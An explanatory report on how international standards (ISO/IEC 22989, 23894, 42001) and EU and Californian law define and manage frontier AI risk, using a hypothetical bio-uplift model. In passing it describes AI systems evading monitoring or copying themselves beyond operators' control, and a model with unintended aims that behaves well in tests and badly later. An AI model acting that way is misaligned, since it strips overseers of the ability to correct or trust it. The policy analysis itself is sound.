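# How formal international AI standards cover frontier and catastrophic risk

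## Standards bodies, their documents and the risks in question

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, agreed by interested parties and approved by a recognised body. Standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, for example, and how laboratories test bicycle helmets. Since 2018 the main international standards bodies have been writing standards for artificial intelligence, on subjects such as vocabulary, risk management, data quality and testing. Over the same period, AI developers and governments grew worried that general-purpose models might cause more serious harms, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or acting in ways their operators can no longer stop. Whether formal standards address these harms depends partly on who writes them and what approval process a draft must pass before publication.

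### The bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies, one per country, based in Geneva. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. Their interests overlap in computing, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of JTC 1 handles AI and first met in April 2018.

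ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists SC 42's work areas as foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases, governance, computational approaches, testing, and ethical and societal concerns. None is specific to general-purpose models, but all are broad enough to include work on them. SC 42 also advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with products containing AI, from medical devices to railways.

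The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the British Standards Institution (BSI) and Germany's DIN. Companies cannot join. Each country settles its position in its own "mirror committee". The US committee is part of INCITS, an ANSI-accredited organisation for information technology standards, and companies, agencies and academics debate there how the country should vote. BSI and DIN run their own mirror committees.

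Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the joint rulebook for technical work, gives each country one vote in joint committees (ISO/IEC, 2026), so the United States has the same voting power as Ireland. Countries that commit to active work are "P-members" and have a duty to vote. Observers, or "O-members", may comment and attend. Working groups draft the standards. P-members appoint the experts in these groups, but the experts serve in a personal capacity. An engineer at an AI company can therefore write much of a standard, but the company has no vote on it. SC 42's chair and secretariat are American, but both must set national positions aside.

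Outside organisations can participate as liaisons. ISO lists the European Commission, the Partnership on AI and the benchmarking group MLCommons among the organisations with the fullest liaison status, which lets them appoint experts and propose new projects but not vote. The same list includes the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes its own standards. Individuals or companies vote on IEEE standards, so a developer can vote directly.

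Europe has a parallel system. Like ISO, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) are associations of national bodies, and BSI and DIN belong to the European system as well as to ISO. According to the European Commission, CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. JTC 21 writes the European AI standards, including those the Commission has requested to support the EU AI Act. Under an agreement between CEN and ISO, it can also adopt an international text in full.

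### Kinds of document

The word "standard" covers documents of very different force. An International Standard has to pass the most demanding vote. A Technical Specification may also contain requirements, but a committee publishes one when an International Standard is not yet achievable. Part 2 of the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021) lists the possible reasons: too little support, doubt about consensus, or a subject still in technical development. A Technical Specification can therefore result from a failure to agree, but the document type alone does not show which reason applied.

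A Publicly Available Specification is meant to meet an urgent market need and requires approval by only a simple majority of the P-members voting. ISO or IEC can also adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. A Technical Report needs the same majority but is purely informative. It can survey the state of the art, for example, but cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions.

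European standards carry the letters EN. ISO describes them as mandatory for CEN's members, meaning that the national standards bodies must adopt them, but they are not binding on companies. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests and CEN and CENELEC write. The Commission then checks it against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must prove any breach. The current AI request covers ten areas, all for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems. General-purpose models instead have a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not provide that presumption.

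In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity must meet, while "should" marks a recommendation. IEEE's drafting rules make the same distinction. Even a "shall" is not legally binding until a law or contract refers to the standard.

ISO and IEC also require anything that follows a "shall" to be objectively verifiable, so Part 2 rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They prefer performance requirements to design requirements. In Part 2's example, a performance requirement for a table would state the load and tilt it must withstand, rather than specify "four wooden legs". They also prefer tests on the finished product to rules about how the maker works.

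These preferences are hard to satisfy for a dangerous AI model. A standard cannot require that "the model shall not give substantial help towards a biological weapon" until experts agree on a test for "substantial". It can already require that "the developer shall record its assessment of biological misuse", because an auditor can ask for the file. Where tests are missing, the verifiability rule probably leads drafters to require paperwork, contrary to the rulebook's stated preference.

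Companies can be certified against some standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and independent bodies, rather than ISO itself, audit and certify companies against them. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, is guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests to how a company manages its AI work but does not show how any particular model behaves.

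### From proposal to publication

A new edition of Part 1 came into force on 5 October 2026. It sets out the following path to an International Standard.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A committee studies a subject that is not ripe for a project | Lapses after 24 months without a proposal |
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start | 12-week ballot, or 8 by decision of the chair |
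| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | National bodies comment on successive drafts | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on a full draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central offices correct errors and publish | Within 6 weeks |

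Even with the 8-week proposal ballot and a single 8-week round of comments, the ballots, comments and publication on this path take about 40 weeks, excluding drafting. Committees can shorten this because a chair may skip the committee stage, and a draft that passes enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. ISO (2026) told its members in a letter about the new edition that every project must now reach approval within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, with a single extension of up to 12 months for International Standards. A project that used all the time allowed, including the preliminary stage, would take a little over six years to reach its final vote.

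Until the end of the committee stage, decisions require consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership judges whether there is consensus. Consensus does not require unanimity, and the leadership may record an objection, try in good faith to resolve it, and proceed.

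After that, countries vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes that lack technical comments. Suppose 30 P-members vote 21 to 9 in favour, and 10 other national bodies vote 8 to 2 in favour. The draft has enough support among P-members, at 70%, but it fails because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5%, are against. If one country had voted for it instead of against, it would have passed. When a draft fails, the committee can revise it, turn it into a Technical Specification or drop it.

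No single country or company can veto a standard under these rules, so a claim that the formal bodies "could not agree" on some risk implies that a sizeable bloc opposed the standard or that the leadership saw no consensus. A subject can also be left out without any disagreement, because nobody proposes a project or too few countries can staff it. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and in a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those in favour must also supply experts. Knowledge of the most advanced AI models is concentrated in a few countries, though a committee can ask for an exemption when only a very small number of members have the expertise.

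### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, whose abilities could cause severe harm. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one job, such as reading X-rays. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) use "frontier AI" a little more broadly, for general-purpose systems that can perform many tasks. They find that most AI risk management standards predate such systems and were designed for narrow AI.

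The catastrophic risks in question, those of mass casualties or comparable large-scale harm, fall into five groups.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model might help someone plan, obtain, make or release one. Analysts speak of "uplift": how much further a person gets with the model than with textbooks and a search engine.
- Cyber offence. A model finds and exploits flaws in software, or carries out a whole intrusion, at a scale or skill that its user could not otherwise reach.
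- Loss of control. People can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it evades monitoring or copies itself to machines they do not manage.
- Automated AI research. Models do the work of AI researchers, and capabilities may then grow faster than anyone can test them. This is less a harm of its own than something that makes the other four arrive sooner.
- Harmful manipulation. A model shifts the beliefs or behaviour of many people by deception or targeted persuasion.

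The EU's Code of Practice singles out four of these. Automated AI research owes its place mainly to developers' own safety frameworks.

Some of the five groups of risk suit a standard better than others. Weapons uplift and cyber offence can be tested in trials where people or models attempt a task and somebody scores the result. Loss of control is much harder to test, since the worrying behaviour may not appear while anyone is watching. The usual first step in product safety, stating what the product is for, is difficult for all five because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues consider the existing methods for anticipating misuse immature, and they report a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI. The lack of consensus is a particular difficulty for ISO and IEC, whose own definition of a standard comes with the advice to build on consolidated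 results of science, technology and experience.

### Five levels of coverage

A standard can mention misuse but do little to address it, as the example of a hypothetical model shows. Its developer trained it with 3×10^26 arithmetic operations, which exceeds the computing thresholds in current EU and Californian law. The model can give novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. The developer deploys it as an agent, which not only answers questions but also runs code, sends messages and places orders for its users.

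A document can deal with the biological risk from this model at five levels. The sample wording is invented.

1. It names the risk: "Harms from AI may include the development of weapons."
2. It defines the risk: "Biological uplift is the increase in a novice's chance of producing a harmful agent when using the model."
3. It requires a process: "The developer shall assess biological uplift before release and record the result."
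4. It sets a test or threshold: "The developer shall not release the model if novices using it complete twice as many steps of a set laboratory protocol as novices using only the internet."
5. It lets an outsider check: "An accredited laboratory shall repeat the test and report the result to the regulator."

Under the wording at levels one and two, the developer releases the model as planned. At level three, the developer writes an assessment first, but the text still allows it to conclude that the risk is acceptable. The model first fails at level four, assuming it gives enough help to cross the threshold. At level five, someone other than the developer also learns the result.

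The type of document limits the level it can reach. A Technical Report cannot go above level two because it is not allowed to contain requirements. A guidance standard can recommend a process or a test, but a developer can ignore every "should" without breaching it. The level also applies to a particular risk, not the whole document. For example, a document might set a precise test for whether an operator can halt an agent but not address biological risks.

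A standard can also meet a higher level without meeting all the lower ones. An outside auditor can certify that the developer of this model has a risk management process, with owners, records and annual reviews, even though the standard behind the certificate never mentions biological uplift or includes a test for it. Such an audit verifies only the process, so when a text is said to meet the fifth level, it matters exactly what an outsider can verify.

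## How standards and laws define foundation, general-purpose and frontier models

Definitions determine which models a rule about dangerous models covers. SC 42 keeps its shared definitions in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), known as ISO/IEC 22989. The cover of ISO/IEC's corrected French version labels it a "horizontal document", meaning that many committees are supposed to build on it. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), adopted the text unchanged, and national standards bodies had until December 2023 to withdraw anything that conflicted with it. The EU and California have since put their own definitions into law, and these sort models quite differently.

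### The 2022 vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates "outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. The AI Act's definition is similar but refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", without specifying whose they are. This difference matters because people can lose control of a system when it pursues an objective that nobody chose. ISO's definition still covers such a system, since its developers will have given it some objectives too, but it leaves out the objectives that nobody chose.

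The vocabulary also distinguishes general AI, which handles a broad range of tasks "with a satisfactory level of performance", from narrow AI, which focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem. It lists "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a synonym for general AI, so any competent chatbot counts as AGI on a literal reading. A note adds that people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. Neither sense identifies frontier AI. The main definition covers both a model that writes passable emails, poems and code and one that can plan a cyberattack, while the stronger sense excludes models that fall well short of the full human range but could still be dangerous.

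The entry for autonomy comes closest to loss of control. A system is autonomous if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight". A system that merely runs without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". An agent that places orders all day unsupervised is therefore automated, and is autonomous only if it can change its goal or intended domain of use. The AI Act uses the word more loosely, for a property that every AI system may have to a varying degree. ISO's stricter sense could be useful in a standard on loss of control, but the vocabulary lists autonomy as a neutral characteristic.

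ISO/IEC 22989 defines control in the general engineering sense, as purposeful action on a process to meet specified objectives. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a person or another external agent intervene in its functioning. These definitions fit a factory robot with a stop button, but they leave open what controllability means for a system that evades monitoring or copies itself elsewhere.

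ISO and IEC published their AI vocabulary in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it had no entries for generative AI, foundation models or large language models. The machine learning examples in its table of contents are neural networks, Bayesian networks, decision trees and support vector machines, and the applications are fraud detection, automated vehicles and predictive maintenance. It defined "model" as any "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of a system, process or data, which is broad enough to cover physical scale models. One of its notes used the phrase "AI model", but the vocabulary didn't define it separately. The missing definition matters because one company often develops a model and many others build products on it, and rules on frontier AI mostly address the company that develops the model.

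### The draft amendment on generative AI

SC 42 began to fill these gaps in October 2023, when it registered Amendment 1. ISO/IEC opened the committee ballot in October 2024, and all national bodies voted on the full draft between 25 August and 17 November 2025.

The draft from ISO/IEC (2025) adds 17 entries to the vocabulary's list of terms. Four of them matter most for frontier AI:

- An AI model is a model used in an AI system.
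- A generative AI system is an AI system based on techniques and models that aim to generate new content, such as text, code or video.
- A foundation model is an AI model that handles a wide range of tasks, or that someone could readily adapt to them, in one or more domains.
- A large language model is a machine learning model that encodes the functioning of natural language, has a large number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and helps with a variety of language tasks.

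The foundation model entry is broad. A model qualifies if someone could readily adapt it to many tasks, even if it performs few of them as supplied, and the tasks may all lie in a single domain, such as chemistry. A note describes training on a large amount of data as typical, but the definition does not require it. The entry for large language models gives no figure for a "large number" of parameters, and a note states only that such models can require "significant compute" to train.

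The other 13 entries cover techniques and components, including tokens, prompts, transformers and diffusion models. None of the 17 concerns harm or distinguishes very capable models from weak ones. A catalogue summary of the draft does list some risks among its topics: hallucination (false or ungrounded output), jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads). These weaknesses can occur in an ordinary chatbot. A jailbreak matters much more when the model can help with a weapon, but the new terms do not capture that difference.

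The draft also adds two sentences on alignment to the vocabulary's passage on societal impact. The first describes AI alignment as the effort to ensure that the use and outcomes of AI systems align with human values, human expectations and "human-centric objectives". The second describes safety alignment as the part of AI alignment that implements safeguards within the system and its use.

The ISO description of alignment is a notable addition to a standards text, but it is thin. Its explanation is circular, and it gives no guidance on what to do when human values conflict. It also concerns use and outcomes, whereas AI safety researchers more often use "alignment" for whether a model's own aims match what its developers intended, because a model with other aims might behave well in tests and badly later. A company could meet the ISO description for years with such a model, as long as the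 outcomes stayed acceptable.

The two sentences are also weaker because they appear in the explanatory part of the standard, outside its numbered terms. Later standards usually open with a clause that adopts the "terms and definitions" of ISO/IEC 22989, and that clause would probably not cover them. On the five levels of coverage, the two sentences name alignment and partly define it.

ISO and IEC had not published the amendment by mid-2026. Their project record listed its status as "close of voting", dated 18 November 2025, and the European record of the same draft gives a publication date of 17 March 2027. If that date holds, the 12-page draft will have taken almost three and a half years from registration to publication, and an international definition of "foundation model" will appear more than four years after ChatGPT's release. The public records show no failed ballot, so the delay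 by itself is not evidence that countries disagreed about the content.

ISO/IEC registered a second amendment on 26 October 2025, while voting on the first was still open. Its subject is not public. The project record has no subtitle, and the German standards body's entry adds only that SC 42's working group on foundational standards is responsible. The next day, ISO/IEC registered another untitled amendment, to its framework for machine learning systems. The dates suggest the two are related, but it is unclear whether either will deal with frontier AI.

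### The EU's two tiers

The EU legislated sooner, publishing its AI Act in July 2024. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models in two tiers, with additional duties for those that carry systemic risk. Article 3 of the Act, which the European Commission provides online, contains the definitions.

A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, as an example but does not require it. The definition is narrower than ISO's draft definition of a foundation model because the model itself has to show generality and competence, and the possibility of adapting it is not enough.

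"Competently" and "wide range" are open to interpretation, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a numerical threshold. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on numbers of the kind computers use for fractions. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that meets it can still fall outside the definition if it does just one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. A model trained with less computation can also qualify if it is general enough.

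The upper tier depends on two linked definitions. High-impact capabilities are those at least as strong as the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products built on the model.

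Since these definitions compare models with one another, the threshold for meeting them rises as models improve. Suppose that only the best model today can help a novice work towards a biological weapon, and that in two years dozens of ordinary models can do the same. The danger would be greater, but because it would no longer be specific to the most advanced models, the definition of systemic risk, read literally, would no longer cover it.

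A fixed compute figure reduces this problem. Article 51 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, and it can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex that include the number of parameters, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, states that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality" as well as of capabilities, so the Act uses compute as a proxy for what a model can do.

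*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, points out that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another recital, also in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, exempts a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. These exceptions suit most software, but they suit loss of control and automated AI research less well, since a developer might run its strongest model on its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it at all.

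### California's frontier model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

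In California, a model must exceed the figure to count as a frontier model, whereas the EU's figure creates a presumption that developers can contest. California officials cannot designate a model below the figure, even if it proves dangerous, and developers cannot seek an exemption for a model above it. The definition also covers models that a company has trained but not released. A separate definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It affects what developers of frontier models must do, but not which models count as frontier models.

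| Definition | Range of tasks | Training method | Compute | Capability | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI (ISO/IEC 22989) | Broad | None | None | "Satisfactory" | None |
| Foundation model (draft Amendment 1) | Wide, even within one domain | Typical method in a note | None | None | None |
| Large language model (draft Amendment 1) | Variety of language tasks | None | "Significant", in a note | None | None |
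| General-purpose AI model (EU) | Wide range of distinct tasks | Self-supervision as an example | 10^23, indicative | "Competently" performs tasks | None |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | As above | As above | 10^25, creates a presumption | Matches the most advanced models | Yes, through "systemic risk" |
| Frontier model (California) | Wide range of distinctive tasks | Broad data set | 10^26, required | None | None |

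None of these definitions depends on whether a model has a particular dangerous capability. The EU's upper tier comes closest, but for most models the compute figure determines whether they fall into it, at least initially.

### Three models compared

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the practical differences. One is the model from the previous section, which was trained using 3×10^26 operations and can help people trying to make biological weapons.

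Another is a small language model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Its developer trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (3×10^9) × (3×10^12), or 5.4×10^22 operations. The model can chat, summarise and write simple code.

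The last is a large biology model trained on protein and DNA sequences using 2×10^24 operations. It designs new proteins and predicts the effects of mutations, but it cannot hold a conversation. A skilled user might use it to make a virus more dangerous.

| Definition | Hypothetical model | Small language model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI (ISO/IEC 22989) | Yes | Arguably | No |
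| Foundation model (draft Amendment 1) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Large language model (draft Amendment 1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Basis for a generative AI system (draft Amendment 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose AI model (EU) | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | Yes, by presumption | No | No |
| Frontier model (California) | Yes | No | No |

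The legal definitions separate the hypothetical model from the small one by compute, but ISO's draft terms do not. Under ISO's terms, both are foundation models and large language models, even though the hypothetical model took more than 5,000 times as much compute and only one of them helps with weapons. A later standard that placed duties on "foundation models" would require either too much of the small model's developer or too little of the hypothetical model's developer.

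The small model's status in the EU is uncertain because the Act suggests it is general-purpose and the guidelines suggest it is not. A recital of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, as showing significant generality. The small model probably meets that description, but its training compute is below the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP. If its developer had trained it on 9 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion, it would have used 1.6×10^23 FLOP and counted as general-purpose under the guidelines. Open weights don't affect the classification, because the definition applies however a developer places the model on the market.

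The biology model is the most troubling of the three. It may qualify as a foundation model under ISO's draft, which requires only a wide range of tasks within one domain, but the draft attaches no duties to that term. EU law imposes duties for general-purpose models, but this model probably does not count as one, since it generates neither language nor images. If it does not, the Commission could not designate it as a systemic risk, because that category contains only general-purpose models. More compute would not necessarily change this, because even at 3×10^26 operations, lawyers could dispute whether sequence data is a "broad data set" or whether the developer designed the model for generality.

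A definition can cover a narrow but dangerous model if its drafters identify the type of model in advance. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Whether the missing terms hold back later standards

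SC 42 does not have to add frontier AI to its vocabulary before writing duties for it, because its other documents can define terms themselves. Its Technical Specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, TS 8200 (ISO/IEC, 2024), imports the terms of ISO/IEC 22989, including the definition of controllability, and adds its own list of 31 terms. Many come from other standards, but the list includes "safe state" and "out of control state", the latter meaning an unsafe state in which a system cannot listen for or carry out feasible control instructions.

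A future standard on dangerous capabilities could also define a frontier model in its own terms clause, or avoid the label and address "any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations". The lack of an existing definition is therefore not a procedural barrier to setting duties.

A weaker and more plausible claim is that when the vocabulary lacks a term, each project has to negotiate its own definition, and two projects may settle on different meanings. TS 8200 leaves such a gap, because it defines a safe state partly by the absence of "loss of control" but has no entry for that term. The terms it did add were fairly uncontroversial engineering concepts. National bodies might find it much harder to agree on what makes a capability dangerous, but they would face that disagreement in whichever document they tried to define it. A vocabulary entry would not make the first agreement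 any easier, but it would spare later projects from repeating the argument.

There is also a respectable case for leaving frontier AI out of the vocabulary. People use ISO/IEC 22989 for fraud detection and machine maintenance as well as for chatbots, and a description of a technology is more widely usable if it does not also judge the technology. ISO/IEC's *JTC 1 Standing Document on Best Practices Guide for IT Vocabulary* (2015) presents terminology work as a way to write standards that readers interpret consistently across countries. On this view, how much danger a society should accept is a political question for legislators. The compute thresholds support this argument. Those chosen by the EU and California differ by a factor of ten, so an international vocabulary with a single number could have matched at most one of them. That number would also have been slow to correct. The Commission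 can revise 10^25 through secondary legislation, while Amendment 1 was still unpublished more than two and a half years after its registration.

This is a good reason to keep numerical thresholds out of ISO/IEC 22989, but a weaker reason to leave out the concepts. The vocabulary already covers robustness, reliability and controllability, which people care about largely because their absence can cause harm. The draft sentences on alignment also refer to human values and safeguards. SC 42 could define "dangerous capability" as an ability that could enable severe harm, and leave each legislature to decide how much of it to tolerate.

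Leaving thresholds to law is also a problem because lawmakers look to standards for them. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, taking account of similar thresholds in international standards. ISO/IEC 22989 and its draft amendment currently contain no such threshold.

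## What AI risk management standards require

ISO's AI vocabulary places no duties on anyone. For its guidance on managing AI risk, SC 42 adapted ISO 31000, the general risk management guidelines that ISO last revised in 2018 and that apply to any industry. The AI version is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 23894. CEN approved the same text as a European standard in February 2024, and BSI published it in Britain as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024).

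ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice on AI where SC 42 thought it necessary. Three of the eight principles in its opening table carry only the remark "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018".

### The process step by step

Both documents describe the same cycle, and each step leaves much to the organisation. The hypothetical model from the earlier sections, which can give novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, illustrates this.

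**Scope and context.** The organisation decides which activities the process covers and describes its surroundings, including laws, contracts and the expectations of people it affects. ISO/IEC 23894 adds AI-specific items such as ethical guidelines and technology trends. The model's developer must decide whether the process covers only the service it sells or also its own use of the model in research.

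**Risk criteria** are the terms on which the organisation will judge whether a risk matters. *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (2022), by the standard's editor, Microsoft standards officer Peter Deussen, lists several choices the organisation must make, including how to measure consequences and likelihood, how to combine several risks, and how much risk it can bear. Under ISO/IEC 23894 the governing body, usually a board of directors, sets the overall risk appetite, so the developer's board decides what chance of a mass-casualty attack it can accept.

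The contents list from Standards Australia (2023) divides risk identification into assets and their value, risk sources, potential events, existing controls and consequences. The assets can belong to the organisation, individuals or society. An annex lists common risk sources: complex environments, lack of transparency, the level of automation, poor data and other machine learning problems, hardware faults, flaws in the system's life cycle, and immature technology.

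Most of these are reasons a system might work badly, but a model causes biological uplift by answering a question well. Developers would have to think of that risk on their own. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to look out for emerging risks and follow new research, so a diligent team would find it, but a team that worked only from the annex might not.

In risk analysis, the organisation assesses the consequences and likelihood of each risk. To assess the risk that someone uses its model to carry out a biological attack, a developer could run a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model, or ask a few biologists for their opinion. It could also argue that such misuse is unlikely because nobody has yet carried out an attack this way. ISO/IEC 23894 warns that historical information about AI can be limited, which weakens the last argument, but it lets the developer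 choose the method.

During **evaluation**, the organisation compares the results with its criteria to see where it needs to act. If the board set a lenient criterion, the biological risk may need no further action.

**Treatment.** Deussen gives seven options, which come from ISO 31000:

- avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity
- take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity
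- remove the source of the risk
- change its likelihood
- change its consequences
- share it, for example through contracts or insurance
- retain it "by informed decision"

For the biological risk, the developer could cancel the release, remove the relevant material from the training data, or block dangerous requests. It could also buy insurance, or accept the risk and release the model unchanged. The guidance allows all of these treatments, although insurance would protect the developer's finances without making an attack less likely.

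**Review and reporting.** The organisation monitors the results, keeps records and consults the people affected. The developer decides how often to repeat the assessment and how much of it to publish.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 and ISO's risk vocabulary, ISO 31073, both define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad, so a possible lawsuit and the chance that a product sells far better than planned both count as risks.

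ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to write about safety, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition covers only bad outcomes, no matter who suffers them. The EU AI Act has almost the same definition. In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Arcangelo Leone de Castris calls the ISO 31000 approach "organisational" and the Guide 51 approach "product safety". He points out that the methods for making a product work as intended may differ from those for preventing it from harming people.

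The difference is largest when a company could cause far more damage than it could ever pay for. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model that creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, close to the figures US agencies use, the damage would be $1 trillion. Suppose also that a safeguard that costs $30 million a year would halve the probability.

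| | Loss if the attack happens | Expected loss per year | Yearly benefit of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20 billion, all it has | $2 million | $1 million |
| Everyone | $1 trillion | $100 million | $50 million |

A developer with only financial objectives leaves the safeguard out, because it costs 30 times what it saves the company. If the developer counts harm to everyone, the safeguard is worth buying. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any catastrophe large enough to bankrupt a company that contributed to it, because the company's losses stop at bankruptcy.

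The ISO 31000 definition does not require the developer to reason this way. A company can adopt "cause no mass casualties" as an objective, and ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to consider effects on individuals and society. Deussen describes the document as addressing risks to the organisation, including effects on other people as part of those risks. This approach protects outsiders to the extent that the company has made their safety one of its objectives. Guide 51 starts from harm and ties the level of tolerable risk to the current values of society rather than to a board's risk appetite.

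Guide 51 is difficult to apply to biological misuse because it requires a probability. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of past failures, but there are no comparable records for AI-assisted biological attacks, and attackers adapt to safeguards. A developer could adopt the Guide 51 definition, estimate the probability at one in ten million instead of one in 10,000, and still conclude that the safeguard is a waste of money. Someone therefore still has to check the estimate, even though the definition establishes whose losses count.

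SC 42 acknowledges in a note in ISO/IEC 23894 that the differing definitions "can often cause confusion", but it keeps the one from ISO 31000.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and certification

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard in this group that companies can be certified against. It has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality management and information security, so a company already certified to those standards can extend its existing procedures to AI. The full text is available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

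The main clauses use "shall" to require an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its AI risks, employ competent people, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. The risk assessment must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. A separate impact assessment must determine how the system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals and societies. This requirement comes closest to covering catastrophic misuse. The use of AI to develop biological weapons has been discussed publicly for years, so a frontier developer would struggle to argue that such misuse is unforeseeable.

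ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk only as "effect of uncertainty" and lets the organisation decide how to interpret it. According to a note, the organisation should first adopt "a vision of risk adapted to its context", which can be the one in Guide 51.

Two newer documents support ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, advises organisations on how and when to carry out an impact assessment and how to document it. It is guidance, so a company can meet the impact assessment requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 by another method. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including rules on what auditors must know. It should make certificates from different bodies more comparable.

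### Auditing the hypothetical developer

The table follows the biological risk through the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001.

| Requirement | What an auditor can check | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer has documented the scope | Whether to include its internal use of the model |
| Risk criteria | The criteria separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Where the line falls |
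| Risk assessment | The process is designed to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" | Whether to run a trial, and what probability to assign |
| Impact assessment | The record covers foreseeable misuse | Which kinds of misuse to examine, and in what depth |
| Risk treatment | There is a plan, with reasons for including or leaving out controls | Which safeguards to use |
| Remaining risk | The designated managers have accepted it | Who those managers are, and how much they accept |
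| Review | Audits and reviews take place at planned intervals | The length of the intervals |

Suppose the developer runs a trial in which novices complete 60% of the steps in a laboratory protocol with the model and 25% with only the internet. The developer's criterion treats the risk as acceptable unless novices can complete every step. The developer files the results, the designated manager accepts the remaining risk, and the model goes on sale. The auditor finds each document in place and recommends certification. No clause allows the auditor to refuse on the grounds that the accepted risk is too large.

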